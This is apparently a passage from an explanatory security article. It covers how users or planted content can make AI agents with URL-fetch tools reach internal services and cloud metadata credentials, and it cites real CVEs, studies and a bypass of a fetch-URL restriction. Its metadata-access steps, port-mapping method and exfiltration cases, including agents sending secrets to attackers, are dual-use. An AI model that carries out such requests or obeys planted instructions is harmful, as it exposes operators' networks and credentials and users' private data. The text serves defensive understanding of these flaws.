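# How a less-trusted user can reach internal resources through an AI agent that fetches URLs

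## What a fetch tool is and whose privilege is at stake

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and act on their results. Many agents have a fetch tool that requests a URL and returns the response, so a user can ask about a web page without pasting it into the chat. The request comes from the machine that runs the tool. If that machine is inside a private network, a user who can only chat with the agent may be able to get responses from internal services they couldn't reach directly.

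Suppose Marlow Cycles, a bicycle retailer, puts a help assistant on its website. An anonymous visitor asks it to summarize the page at http://10.20.0.15/. The address belongs to a dashboard inside the company's network, where staff monitor order volumes and server load. The visitor's own browser can't reach the dashboard, but the assistant fetches the page and tells the visitor how many orders came in during the last hour and that two servers are short of memory. The visitor didn't lie or hide any instructions, and the assistant did the job Marlow gave it, which was to summarize pages that people ask about.

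### Addresses, and the machine that uses them

A URL is the full address of something on a network. It gives a protocol (http or https), a host, sometimes a port number that identifies one program on that host, and a path to a particular page. The host can appear as a hostname, a readable name such as www.example.com, or as an IP address, the number that networks use to route traffic. When a URL contains a hostname, the machine making the request first looks up its IP address.

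Some IP addresses lead to different machines depending on where the request starts. A private address such as 10.20.0.15 works only inside an organization's own network, and thousands of organizations use the same ranges. A loopback address such as 127.0.0.1 always connects a machine to itself. If the visitor types http://127.0.0.1/ into a browser, the browser contacts the visitor's laptop, but if the visitor gives the same URL to the assistant, the fetch tool contacts the server it runs on.

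A fetch tool is usually small. *mcp-server-fetch* (2025) is a package for fetching pages through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. It takes a URL and, optionally, a maximum number of characters (5,000 by default), a starting position and a switch for raw content. It returns the page as lightly formatted text. A model can read a long page in pieces by changing the starting position, so the character limit does little to restrict what a patient user can extract. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a test application called TicketOracle, in which a chatbot answers questions about concerts. Its single tool takes a URL, sends an HTTP GET request (the ordinary request for reading a page) and returns the response cut to a fixed length. Neither tool takes the identity of the requesting user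 as an input.

Where the tool runs is a separate choice from how it is designed, and it matters more. With Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the model decides when to fetch and Anthropic's API retrieves the page. As described, the request starts on Anthropic's side, so it should have no more access to Marlow's dashboard than an outsider has. If an operator (the person or organization that deploys the agent and decides what it may reach) runs a nearly identical function on a company machine, the request starts from that machine, which may be able to reach the dashboard.

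### Server-side request forgery and the confused deputy

Security engineers knew this pattern as server-side request forgery (SSRF) long before language models could call tools. In SSRF, someone makes a server send a request, from its own network position, to a destination that person should not be able to reach. MITRE's *CWE-918*, the SSRF entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example in a few lines of code that accept a URL from a user, fetch the contents and print them. MITRE classes the code as vulnerable because it doesn't check the URL. A general-purpose fetch tool does the same thing by design, with a model between the user and the request.

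MITRE marks the weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products and its prevalence in ordinary web servers as undetermined. These ratings are editors' labels, not counts. The entry also includes a real case from April 2026, in which attackers used an image-loading feature in a language-model toolkit to scan for open ports. An Internet-Draft by Mohiuddin on the security of MCP servers also collects public reports of SSRF in fetch servers that pass a URL to an HTTP client without validating the IP address.

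MITRE's definition depends on whether the server makes sure that its request goes to "the expected destination". This works well for a program that should only load pictures from one supplier. It gives little guidance for an assistant meant to open whatever page a user mentions, because almost any destination is then expected. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's definition depends on whether the server can reach a location that the attacker normally cannot. Reach here means the resources and operations that a person or program can actually use over the network. Comparing the reach of the server and the attacker still makes sense when the tool is meant to fetch anything.

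SSRF is one form of an older problem, the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority for a requester who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and the engineers let it write files in its home directory so that it could store them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler open it and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

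Hardy traced the fault to a program running with "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler held both the user's permissions and its own, and it could not specify which to use for a given file. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this kind of permission ambient authority. It applies to whatever a program does, without being named in the individual request. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for the right person. On their analysis, the problem in Hardy's story is that one party chose the file and another party's permission opened it. Similarly, at Marlow Cycles, the visitor chooses the URL, and Marlow's server can reach it because of the server's position on the network.

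The word "confused" can mislead, since the compiler did not malfunction. Hardy insisted that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the permission to write in the home directory. A fetch tool can go wrong the same way. It may be harmless on a machine that can reach only the public internet, then become a liability when someone moves it, unchanged, to a server that can reach the dashboard. Hardy also considered the obvious fix of having the compiler refuse certain file names, but rejected it because some users might have legitimate access to the directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in it. Both objections also apply to a list of forbidden addresses for a fetch tool.

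The label is too broad to rely on heavily, however. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the catalogue's broader entry for confused deputies, acknowledges that the idea could apply to most vulnerabilities that require an active attacker. The entry's more useful point is that when a program forwards a request without preserving its original source, the program itself appears to be the source. A firewall that would have blocked the visitor lets the request through because it comes from Marlow's own server.

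### Who gives the instruction, and which way the data goes

Discussions of agent security often run together three situations that need different defences:

- **Direct request.** A user asks the agent for a resource that the user should not have, and the contents come back in the reply.
- **Planted instruction.** A third party hides text in a page, review or document, and the agent follows it while working for an innocent user.
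- **Outbound leak.** The agent sends private data to an outside address.

Marlow's visitor made a direct request. A planted instruction is instead a form of prompt injection, in which instructions, often hidden in content the agent reads, make the model depart from what its operator or user intended. Prompt injection can also cause an outbound leak, and much of the research studies the two together. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran an agent 480 times, each time with the same harmless request to summarize a page. The page's metadata contained instructions to send a secret to an outside server. The attack succeeded in about 89% of runs, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successes. The researchers used a small open model with a minimal system prompt and placed the secrets in plain view, so the result is better evidence of how the attack works than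 of how often it would succeed against commercial products.

Lan and colleagues also describe their agent as a confused deputy, but their agent was confused in a different way, because it could not reliably tell what its user intended. At Marlow Cycles, the visitor clearly wants the page but lacks permission to see it, and a model that understood the request better would not grant it.

Anthropic limits its fetch tool to URLs that the user has provided or that earlier searches and fetches have returned, and still warns of a residual risk. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, quotes the company's advice to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive information. The URL limit makes it harder for a planted instruction to get the agent to compose a new URL containing a secret. Inside a private network, the same limit would not stop a user from directly requesting an internal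 URL, because it allows URLs that the user provides.

Terminology in the literature is not settled. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use "prompt injection" both for planted text and for messages that attackers type into the chat themselves. Some of their examples try to deceive the model, for instance by claiming that the application's engineers have authorized full access for maintenance. But they also apply the label to a publicly documented case in which someone asked a shop's chatbot for the contact information on an order number and received another customer's email address. The question contained no trick, and the lookup behind the chatbot never checked whether the person asking owned the order. Calling this an injection directs defenders to how easily the model can be deceived rather than to the missing check.

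### The users and resources at Marlow Cycles

Marlow's assistant runs on a server that the company rents from a cloud provider, and its fetch tool runs on the same machine. Three kinds of people talk to it. The anonymous visitor has a browser and an internet connection. The employee works on the company network and has an account on the staff wiki. The administrator has all of that and can also log in to the server. Each of them can open some resources without the assistant's help:

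| Resource | Where it listens | Login | Who can open it without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | Public address | None | Everyone |
| Staff wiki | Private address | One account per person | Employees and administrators |
| Metrics dashboard | Private address | None | Employees and administrators, from the company network |
| Administration API | Loopback address of the assistant's server | None | Administrators, after logging in to the server |
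| Cloud metadata service | Fixed local address | None | Administrators, after logging in to the server |

An API is an interface for programs instead of people. Marlow's administration API lists, creates and deletes customer accounts. TicketOracle has a similar administrative API that listens only on the loopback address. Some of its routes delete users or events, and the chatbot's fetch tool can trigger them with the same GET request it uses for reading, so a tool that looks read-only may not be. The metadata service gives a cloud machine its settings and often temporary credentials. If the assistant fetched those credentials and repeated them in a reply, the visitor could perhaps use them without the assistant.

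The assistant has no wiki account, so when a visitor asks it to fetch a wiki page, both get only the login form. The dashboard, the administration API and the metadata service don't require a login because they trust requests based solely on where they come from on the network. An attacker still needs an address to request, but this is a modest obstacle. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian assume an outsider who has no credentials, knows only that the application has a fetch tool, and guesses internal paths from common naming habits.

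A less-trusted user is someone who is allowed to direct the agent but not to use everything the agent can reach. At Marlow, both employees and visitors are less-trusted users. An employee who asks the assistant about the dashboard learns only what they could already see in their own browser. But if the same employee asks for the administration API's list of customer accounts, the assistant will fetch that too, even though only administrators should be able to see it.

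## How a place on the network works as a credential

Marlow's administration API listens only on the loopback address, so its engineers assumed that anyone who could send it a request had already logged in to the server. They didn't require a separate login for the API, which is why it gives the assistant the customer list. Many internal services rely on a similar arrangement because it means one less password for staff and less work for engineers. The arrangement is safe as long as every program on the server acts only for people who are allowed to use the server, but a fetch tool that accepts URLs from strangers acts for other people too.

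### What each kind of service accepts as proof

A service that listens on the loopback address treats a program's presence on the same machine as proof of permission. The MCP server for MarkItDown, a Microsoft tool that converts files and web pages into text for language models, relies on this. According to the copy of its documentation that Socket hosts, the server has no authentication and runs with the privileges of the user who started it, so users should keep it on the loopback address.

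Microsoft (2026) describes how such trust failed in a development version of AutoGen Studio, its software for building agents. A malicious page opened by a web-browsing agent could reach a local service and run code on the machine. Microsoft fixed the flaw during development, and the published package doesn't include the affected component. Unlike a visitor's direct request at Marlow, the attack used planted content, but both depend on a local service that accepts any request from its own machine. Microsoft advises authenticating, authorizing and isolating such services even on loopback.

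Marlow's dashboard at 10.20.0.15 uses a weaker check. A firewall at the edge of the company network drops connections from the internet, and the dashboard answers any request that reaches it. Being on the network is therefore the only permission a machine needs, and the office printer and the assistant's server have it as well as an employee's laptop. Companies often put databases behind the same kind of firewall, with or without a password. Many databases use their own protocols instead of HTTP, so a fetch tool gets little from them. Search engines and databases with an HTTP interface are more exposed.

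When a server requires no authentication, the address it listens on can determine how many machines have access. *mcp-atlassian*, a widely used MCP server that connects agents to Atlassian's workplace software, accepted connections from outside its own machine by default and required no authentication, so anyone on the same network could reach it, as Bishop Fox explains. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* reports that two HTTP requests from the local network were enough to run code on the machine. Pluto Security had seen no attackers using the flaw when it published, and version 0.17.0 fixed it. If the server had listened only on loopback, a stranger on the same office Wi-Fi could not have connected to it directly, but a fetch tool on the same machine still could have.

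A source-address rule is narrower. The service, or a firewall in front of it, accepts requests only from IP addresses on a list. An attacker on another network can't easily forge a listed address, because the replies go to the machine that actually has that address and the connection never completes. The rule therefore identifies the sending machine fairly well. A request from a fetch tool on a listed machine passes because it does come from that machine. The rule may also admit more machines than its author intended, since all the computers behind a shared gateway can appear under one address.

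A cluster is a group of machines that run many small programs and let them call each other by internal names. Running inside the cluster usually serves as a program's credential. In Kubernetes, the most common cluster software, any program can connect to any other unless an administrator adds rules against it. Teams sometimes leave the APIs between their own programs without a login because they assume only those programs can find them.

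LibreChat, an open-source chat application, had a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Its Actions feature lets users set up agents that call other services. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's cybersecurity institute, records that Actions did not restrict by default which services an agent could call. Agents could therefore reach internal components, such as the API that looks up documents for the model.

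*CVE-2025-66201*, from Croatia's CERT.hr, covers another flaw in the same feature. A logged-in user could reach addresses open only to the LibreChat server, including cloud metadata services. CERT.hr lists version 0.8.1-rc2 as the fix, while INCIBE lists that version as vulnerable to the other flaw. The developers had evidently closed one route to the internal network but left another open by default.

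At best, a network address identifies a machine. The operators of these services treat it as evidence of who is making a request, which doesn't work when the machine accepts requests from people with different permissions. This is another example of ambient authority. Marlow's dashboard can't tell an administrator's request from an anonymous visitor's. A login for each user would supply the missing information, but only if the assistant passed it to the dashboard.

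### From one read to a cloud account

A visitor who reads the dashboard through Marlow's assistant needs the assistant for every new page, so Marlow can end the access by switching it off. The cloud metadata service is more dangerous because it returns credentials that a visitor can copy and use without the assistant.

A program on a cloud machine often needs other cloud services, for example to save files in storage. Engineers can give it a permanent key, but permanent keys leak and stay valid for years. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a monitoring software vendor's survey of its own customers, recommends short-lived credentials from the cloud platform instead. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program running on a rented virtual machine (an EC2 instance) can get these from the metadata service. Engineers never have to store a secret on the machine, because the service accepts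 the machine's place in the cloud as the credential.

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all provide settings to virtual machines at 169.254.169.254, so a program doesn't have to guess the address. The address is link-local, which means it works only on a machine's immediate network connection and routers don't forward traffic to it. Each virtual machine that contacts it gets its own settings.

Next the program finds the name of its role, which is a set of permissions that the operator attaches to the machine. Tenable explains that in the original version of AWS's service, a GET request with no headers returns the role's name, and a second GET request that includes the name returns the role's credentials. Headers are labelled lines sent with a request that aren't part of the URL. Since neither request needs them, a tool that accepts only a URL can make both.

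AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that the credentials give the program every permission the operator has defined for the role. They are temporary, and AWS makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. The page also warns customers not to expose the credentials when using services that make HTTP calls. That warning applies to fetch tools.

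As Datadog points out, cloud providers expose their APIs to the internet by design, so stolen credentials work from anywhere. Suppose the role on Marlow's server lets it read customer invoices in cloud storage and write nightly backups. The visitor copies the credentials from the chat to a laptop and can then read the invoices and overwrite the backups, even though the fetch tool could only read pages. If Marlow notices and shuts down the assistant, the copied credentials keep working until they expire or someone revokes the role's sessions.

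How much the visitor gains depends on the machine's role. A machine without a role has no role credentials to give out. A role can also be more powerful than it looks. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) describes a ready-made AWS policy for using AWS's software marketplace. Anyone who holds this policy can start a new machine, attach a privileged role to it and so gain full control of the account. Datadog also found that 14% of organizations run machines in the central account that manages all their other AWS accounts, up from 9% in 2025. One compromised program there can lead to the compromise of the whole organization.

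Operators can make stolen credentials harder to use from elsewhere with a data perimeter, a rule that accepts valid credentials only if the request also comes from a trusted account or network. Location is then required in addition to a credential, so the rule would reject a request from the visitor's laptop. Datadog found such rules in 55% of organizations, up from 40% a year earlier. Most of these organizations apply them to individual resources, such as one storage area, so they haven't necessarily protected everything a role can open.

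The best-known example is the 2019 breach of Capital One, an American bank, which Datadog's *State of AWS Security* cites as a case of this technique. An intruder obtained the temporary credentials of a role that the bank used for a web firewall on AWS, then used them to list and copy files from the bank's cloud storage. The files held information on about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada. The role had permission to read credit card applications, though a firewall has no obvious need to, and anyone who held the role's credentials could read them too. Later that year, AWS introduced a stricter version of its metadata service.

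### What the main clouds require

AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata* describes the original service, IMDSv1, as a request/response method and the newer one, IMDSv2, as session-oriented. According to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*, a program starts a session by sending a PUT request, a type of HTTP request that normally stores data. The reply contains a session token, which the program must include in a header with each later GET request. A tool that can send only GET requests cannot get a token. TicketOracle's fetch tool has this limit, and *mcp-server-fetch* doesn't let its caller choose a method or a header.

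According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, the session token lasts between one second and six hours and works only from the instance where the session began. The role credentials that a program reads with the token don't have this restriction. To tie them to the instance they were issued for, an operator has to add conditions to the permissions, as Datadog Security Labs describes.

IMDSv2 also has two defences against equipment that relays other people's traffic. It doesn't issue a token if the request has an X-Forwarded-For header, which proxies commonly add to requests they forward. It also sets a hop limit on the token. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* defines this limit as the number of network hops the response to the PUT request can make, from 1 to 64. At a limit of 1, a misconfigured router can't forward the token to another machine.

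Neither defence does much to stop a fetch tool that runs on the instance itself, because the tool makes a new request there instead of relaying one. The hop limit can block the tool if it runs in a container, a package that isolates a program from the rest of its machine, because traffic between the container and the metadata service may take an extra hop. AWS warns that a limit of 1 can therefore cause problems for containers, and its Amazon Linux 2023 images set the limit to 2. That default keeps legitimate programs in containers working, but it also removes an obstacle for an agent running in one.

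Azure and Google Cloud require a fixed header, but no token, on metadata requests. Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* says that each request must include the header "Metadata: true" and must not include X-Forwarded-For. A program can then get an access token by sending a GET request that names the service it wants to use. Microsoft's example is Azure Resource Manager, through which customers manage what they run on Azure. Google Cloud's header is "Metadata-Flavor: Google", which Google says indicates that the sender intended to retrieve metadata. A comment in network-boot code hosted by QEMU says that Google's server refuses requests without this header.

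The metadata service requires a header because a person who controls only a URL can't add one to the request. But the required values are public and the same for every customer, so they can't work as passwords. They show only that someone wrote the request for the metadata service, which a less-trusted user who can set headers can also do. Microsoft calls its metadata API unauthenticated and tells customers to treat the information as shared among all the applications on the machine.

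Whether a fetch tool gets through therefore depends on how much of the request its user controls. The table assumes that the tool runs on the cloud machine and that no other control blocks the metadata address:

| Metadata service | User chooses only the URL of a GET request | User also sets headers | User sets method and headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, IMDSv1 allowed | Answers | Answers | Answers |
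| AWS, IMDSv2 required | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Azure virtual machine | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Google Cloud virtual machine | Refuses | Answers | Answers |

Tenable's *The Azure Metadata Protection You Didn’t Know Was There* found that Azure App Service, Functions and several other managed services have a stricter check, which requires the values of two environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts). A user who can set headers still has to learn those values.

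Another flaw in the agent's software may make this easier. The Hacker News reports two vulnerabilities in Chainlit, a framework for building chatbots. One was an SSRF flaw that could expose AWS credentials through IMDSv1, and the other let a logged-in user read files on the server, including its environment variables. Chainlit's developers fixed both in December 2025. A similar pair of flaws in an application on App Service could give a user both the secret and a way to send it.

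### How many machines still answer a plain request

When IMDSv1 and IMDSv2 are both enabled, AWS treats a request without the IMDSv2 headers as an IMDSv1 request and answers it, so IMDSv2 adds protection only when the operator makes it mandatory.

Datadog's figures show that IMDSv2 enforcement has risen steadily but is still incomplete. In September 2022, its researchers estimated that as many as 93% of EC2 instances did not enforce IMDSv2, which meant they could still accept the older kind of request. The 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* put enforcement at 32%, and Tafani-Dereeper reported in October 2025 that one in two instances enforced it, with lower rates among older instances.

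The numbers come from Datadog's customers and cover machines of every kind, so they don't measure how many agents run on exposed machines. Recently built servers may be exposed less often than average because Amazon Linux 2023 images require IMDSv2 by default, but an agent added to an older server runs under that server's existing settings.

In January 2026, BlueRock, a company that sells security for agents, disclosed that the conversion tool in MarkItDown's MCP server would open any address it received, including web addresses and files on its own machine. On an EC2 instance that allows IMDSv1 and has a role, anyone who can call the tool can make it read the role's credentials and return them as text. BlueRock, quoted by The Hacker News, says this applies to "any user, agent, or attacker calling the tool". Requiring IMDSv2 would stop this theft, because the tool takes only an address. It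 would not stop the same person from reading an internal dashboard, so BlueRock also recommends measures such as blocking private addresses and keeping a list of permitted destinations.

According to *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft*, by the security company OX Security, Microsoft was told that the tool could read any local file and replied that it works as designed. That answer makes sense when one person runs the tool on their own laptop, since they can open the files anyway, but it makes much less sense when an operator connects the tool to a chat assistant that customers can use.

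BlueRock also analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and judged over 36.7% of them likely to have similar SSRF flaws. This estimate covers flaws in the software, but the harm depends on how each server is deployed. The credential theft BlueRock described also requires the server to run on an EC2 instance with a role attached and IMDSv1 enabled, and a less-trusted user must be able to direct the tool.

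Azure's fixed-header requirement has failed in practice. Jacob Krut, a security engineer, was building a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user tailors to a particular task. Its creator can define Actions, which tell it how to call outside APIs. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI did not properly validate the URLs in these definitions, and that Krut used one to reach Azure's metadata service and obtain an access token. Controlling the URL should not have been enough, since the service rejects requests without the header. Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, attributes the attack to headers as well as redirects. Actions let creators set headers because many legitimate APIs need them, so Krut could supply the one Azure expects.

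OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it. According to SecurityWeek, the token could have given access to OpenAI's underlying Azure infrastructure, though how much would have depended on the token's permissions. LibreChat's Actions feature gives users even more control, since it supports various HTTP methods and custom headers, according to INCIBE's entry. An agent with both could complete the IMDSv2 exchange, so requiring IMDSv2 on its machine would not by itself keep the role's credentials from the people who direct the agent.

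## How an ordinary request becomes an escalation

Suppose the visitor to Marlow Cycles doesn't know the dashboard's IP address and guesses a hostname instead. The visitor asks the assistant to summarize http://metrics.marlow.internal/ and a few seconds later reads how many orders came in during the last hour. The request passes through eight stages. Several include a check, but by default none checks whether this visitor is allowed to read the dashboard.

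### The request, stage by stage

1. The visitor sends the message. This uses the visitor's own permission to talk to the assistant, which Marlow gives to everyone. The website may limit how long messages are or how often they arrive.
2. The model chooses a tool and a URL. It receives the message together with Marlow's instructions and a description of each tool. Because the message asks about a particular page, the model picks the fetch tool and copies the URL. At this point it has only produced text, so it hasn't used anyone's access to the network. The only check is the model's own judgement about whether to comply.
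3. The software around the model runs the tool call. It acts on Marlow's authority, since Marlow's engineers set it up to run the fetch calls that the model writes. By default it checks that the call has the right format.
4. The server looks up the name. It asks Marlow's internal name server, which answers machines inside the network, and gets back 10.20.0.15. The visitor's laptop would have got no answer. If the URL already contains an IP address, the server skips this stage.
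5. The server connects to 10.20.0.15, using its own position on the network. The firewall at the edge of the network doesn't block the connection, because both machines are inside.
6. The dashboard returns the page without asking for a login.
7. The model summarizes the page. It receives the text because it works for Marlow, and nothing in the text indicates who may see it.
8. The chat software sends the summary to the visitor's browser, as it does with every answer. It may filter out abusive language, but it doesn't compare the contents with the visitor's permissions.

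A tool call carries very little information. In the format Anthropic documents for its own tool, a fetch call contains the tool's name, an identifier and the URL. The result contains the URL, the page's content, the time of retrieval and the same identifier, so that the software can match it to the call. Neither includes a field that identifies the user, so even if Marlow's chat software records which session sent the message, that information doesn't reach the dashboard.

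Marlow wants visitors to use the assistant. It may also want the assistant's server to reach the dashboard, perhaps because the server reports its own load there. Both permissions are correct, but together they let visitors reach the dashboard through the assistant, which nobody at Marlow decided to allow. An engineer who tested each part separately would find no bug. An investigator would need both logs to reconstruct the event, because the dashboard's log shows a request from the assistant's server and only the chat log shows who asked for it.

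Real tools have been just as permissive. OSV's *GHSA-8f4v-xfm9-3244* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, covers the web-crawling tool in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. The tool accepted any URL, followed redirects and returned the content. Developers who used PraisonAI's ready-made profile for research agents got the tool without choosing it. Version 1.5.128 fixed the flaw.

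### When the model has no say

At Marlow, the model could at least refuse to call the tool. Some software downloads a URL without asking the model at all.

Pydantic AI is a Python library for building agents. Applications built with it may accept a message history, the record of the conversation so far, from the user's side. A user who controls that history can edit it before sending it and can add attachments, which can be URLs instead of files. For some combinations of model provider and file type, the library downloads the file itself and passes the content to the model. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026), the download function did not check whether the URL led to a public address. A user could therefore attach the address of an internal service, and the server would request it.

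The library makes the request without a tool call, while it prepares the conversation for the model, so neither safety training nor the operator's instructions could have stopped it. If the model then accepts the downloaded content, the user can ask what the attached document contains.

Whether an attachment triggered a download depended on the provider. With OpenAI's chat models, the library downloaded audio files and documents. With Anthropic's models it downloaded only plain-text documents, and with one of Google's interfaces it downloaded almost everything. Developers could therefore make an application more or less exposed by switching to another model, even if they changed nothing about the chat.

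The flaw affected only applications that accept message history from outside users, including any that used the library's built-in web chat or its adapters for two common chat protocols. Applications whose developers choose all the URLs were safe. NVD's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, dates from 6 February 2026. Version 1.56.0 of the library addressed the flaw by blocking private addresses by default, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026) later called the fix incomplete for applications that deliberately allow local addresses.

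There is no sign that attackers used the flaw before the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none" but rates the attack as automatable. CISA made the assessment three days after NVD published its record, so it doesn't cover any later attacks on applications that hadn't updated.

### Why defences against prompt injection miss it

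Defences against prompt injection look for instructions that come from someone other than the user. A detector might scan web pages and emails for text that reads like a command. Developers can also mark up the input so that the model can tell data from instructions. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, a series of posts about a practice exercise in attacking agents, warns that a model may not respect this separation.

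Even perfect versions of both defences would let the visitor's request through. The detector would scan the dashboard page and find only order counts and server loads. The markup would correctly identify the visitor's message as an instruction from the user, and the model would follow it.

Bishop Fox uses "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy did, to mean an agent that reads an attacker's content and obeys instructions hidden in it. Measures against such attacks protect users from outsiders, but they don't protect Marlow from its own users. In most of the incidents Bishop Fox cites, an innocent user clicks a link, or the user's assistant reads a malicious email or calendar invitation. In one that is closer to Marlow's case, Bishop Fox says, an agent that monitored a mailing list received a malicious prompt by email and sent confidential data back to the prompt's author.

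Vulnerability reports are inconsistent about this difference. The PraisonAI entry lists a direct request for an internal URL and an instruction planted in a web page as two separate ways to trigger the flaw, but Eric-f (2026), in *AgentScope &lt;= 1.0.18 Server-Side Request Forgery (CWE-918)*, calls a plain request a "prompt injection payload". AgentScope is a framework for building multi-agent applications. The request is "Please create a variation of this image", followed by an internal address. A filter that looks for attempts to override the model's instructions would not detect it, because the request contains no such attempt.

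The address is the only suspicious part of such a message, so a useful detector has to examine addresses. Hermes Codex's *CVE-2026-6604*, a secondary account of the AgentScope flaw, suggests a search pattern for web server logs that matches private IP addresses and the name "localhost". The pattern would match 10.20.0.15 but miss metrics.marlow.internal, a hostname for the same machine.

Anthropic's limit on which URLs its fetch tool may open is a stronger defence against planted instructions, because the tool enforces it regardless of what the model writes. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how planted text might tell the model to add the user's recent answers to the end of an attacker's URL and then open it. The tool blocks the request because the combined URL has never appeared in the conversation.

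In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around the rule. At the time, the tool could also open links found in pages it had fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to identify their user by following the links letter by letter. The links came from a fetched page, so the tool opened them, and Paul read the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of requests. In response, Anthropic stopped the tool from opening links found in pages it has fetched.

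Paul's attack and Anthropic's fix both concern data leaving the conversation, and the tool still accepts a URL that the user typed. The same rule on Marlow's own server would therefore not keep the visitor from the dashboard. It would stop the model from guessing likely internal names for the visitor, and the stricter version would also stop it from following the dashboard's links, but a patient visitor could type those URLs too.

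The rule can also allow a URL that the user didn't supply. When Anthropic launched the tool, Willison pointed out that many applications insert outside content into the user's message, so a URL from a stranger's email could count as the user's. He considered Anthropic's option to list permitted domains much stronger. Such a list limits which domains the tool can reach, no matter who supplies the URL, so it would also restrict the visitor.

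### What comes back to the user

How much the visitor learns depends on how much of the internal service's response reaches the chat.

A response is most useful to the user in full, especially if it contains passwords or keys, because one wrong character makes them useless. In a second report on AgentScope, Eric-f describes a flaw that returned the response without relying on the model to repeat it. The code that prepares audio, images and video for a model downloaded them from any URL, encoded the bytes as text and included them in the server's reply. The encoding can be reversed without a key, so the user could recover an exact copy.

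Giving the visitor a summary instead of the full page usually protects little, because the fetched text stays in the conversation. A visitor who reads that orders are up can ask for the hourly figures and then for the page word for word. Marlow could instruct the model to give only summaries, but then the page would stay secret only if the model followed that instruction with every visitor.

Sometimes the server makes the internal request but the user gets none of the content, which security testers call blind SSRF. The image request in Eric-f's first report leads to a tool that downloads a picture and sends it to OpenAI's API to create a variation. If the URL leads to an internal web page, the API rejects the download because it isn't an image, and the user gets an error. Eric-f confirmed that the server made the internal request but didn't claim to have read the response.

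A user can still learn about the network from errors. If no program is listening on a port, the machine usually refuses the connection at once. If a firewall discards the request without replying, the tool waits until it times out. If a web service answers, the tool returns an error about the image format. A user can repeat the request with different addresses and ports to learn which services exist inside the network.

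Hermes Codex argues that an attacker can "definitively" map a network this way. That goes further than Eric-f's original report and is probably too strong, because agents may reword errors or retry failed requests, and the time a model takes to write its answer varies enough to hide small delays. A 30-second wait, the limit in PraisonAI's tool, would be easier to notice.

An operator can make such mapping harder by returning the same message after the same delay for every failed fetch. Anthropic's tool has separate error codes for a page it couldn't retrieve and for an unsupported type of content. These codes help developers find mistakes when the tool fetches from the public internet, but on Marlow's server they would let a visitor learn whether anything had responded.

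The AgentScope flaw may also be less blind than its name suggests, since OpenAI's API rejects the downloaded material only because of its format. The same report covers a tool that transcribes audio. If Marlow kept recordings of customer calls on an internal server that required no login, that tool could presumably fetch one and return a transcript.

OSV's *GHSA-659x-hm75-hpv7* (2026) lists every AgentScope version up to 1.0.18 as affected by the blind SSRF flaw and reports that the developers did not respond when contacted. It scores the flaw at 7.3 out of 10 on an older severity scale and 5.5 on a newer one. Both scores assume that the harm stays within AgentScope, although SSRF mostly endangers other systems. The Pydantic AI flaw scored 8.6 on the older scale, partly because that assessment counts harm to other systems.

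### Reading requests that change something

A user can also do damage without learning anything, even through a fetch tool that sends only GET requests. Many operators consider such a tool harmless because HTTP reserves GET for reading, but HTTP can't enforce this, and the programmers of each service decide what a GET request does. Eric-f lists side effects on internal services among the possible results of the AgentScope flaw.

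TicketOracle's routes for deleting users are one example, though from a test application. Real internal tools can end up with similar routes for innocent reasons. A plain link is the easiest control to build, and opening it sends a GET request. An engineer might bookmark such a link to restart a service or clear a stuck order. Its URL can also carry values, such as an account number. If only trusted staff can reach the tool, engineers have little reason to add a confirmation step.

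Suppose Marlow's administration API has a route that deletes a customer account when its URL is fetched. The visitor asks the assistant to summarize that URL. The API deletes the account and returns "OK", and the assistant replies that the page contains very little text. Shortening the response or hiding it from the visitor would not prevent the deletion, which happens before the response arrives. A filter that searches replies for confidential data would find none.

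Limiting a fetch tool to GET is still worthwhile because it blocks operations that require another method, including the first step in using AWS's newer metadata service. But to know that the remaining requests are harmless, Marlow would have to check how every service the server can reach handles GET requests, including services that other teams will add later.

### From a new account to a support role

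In Bishop Fox's Otto-Support exercise, a new user gains a role that the system was supposed to withhold. The system is a deliberately vulnerable customer support system, built for security engineers to practise on. The player connects an AI assistant such as Claude Code to an MCP server with 19 tools across four privilege levels, and starts as a new user with access to only a few of them.

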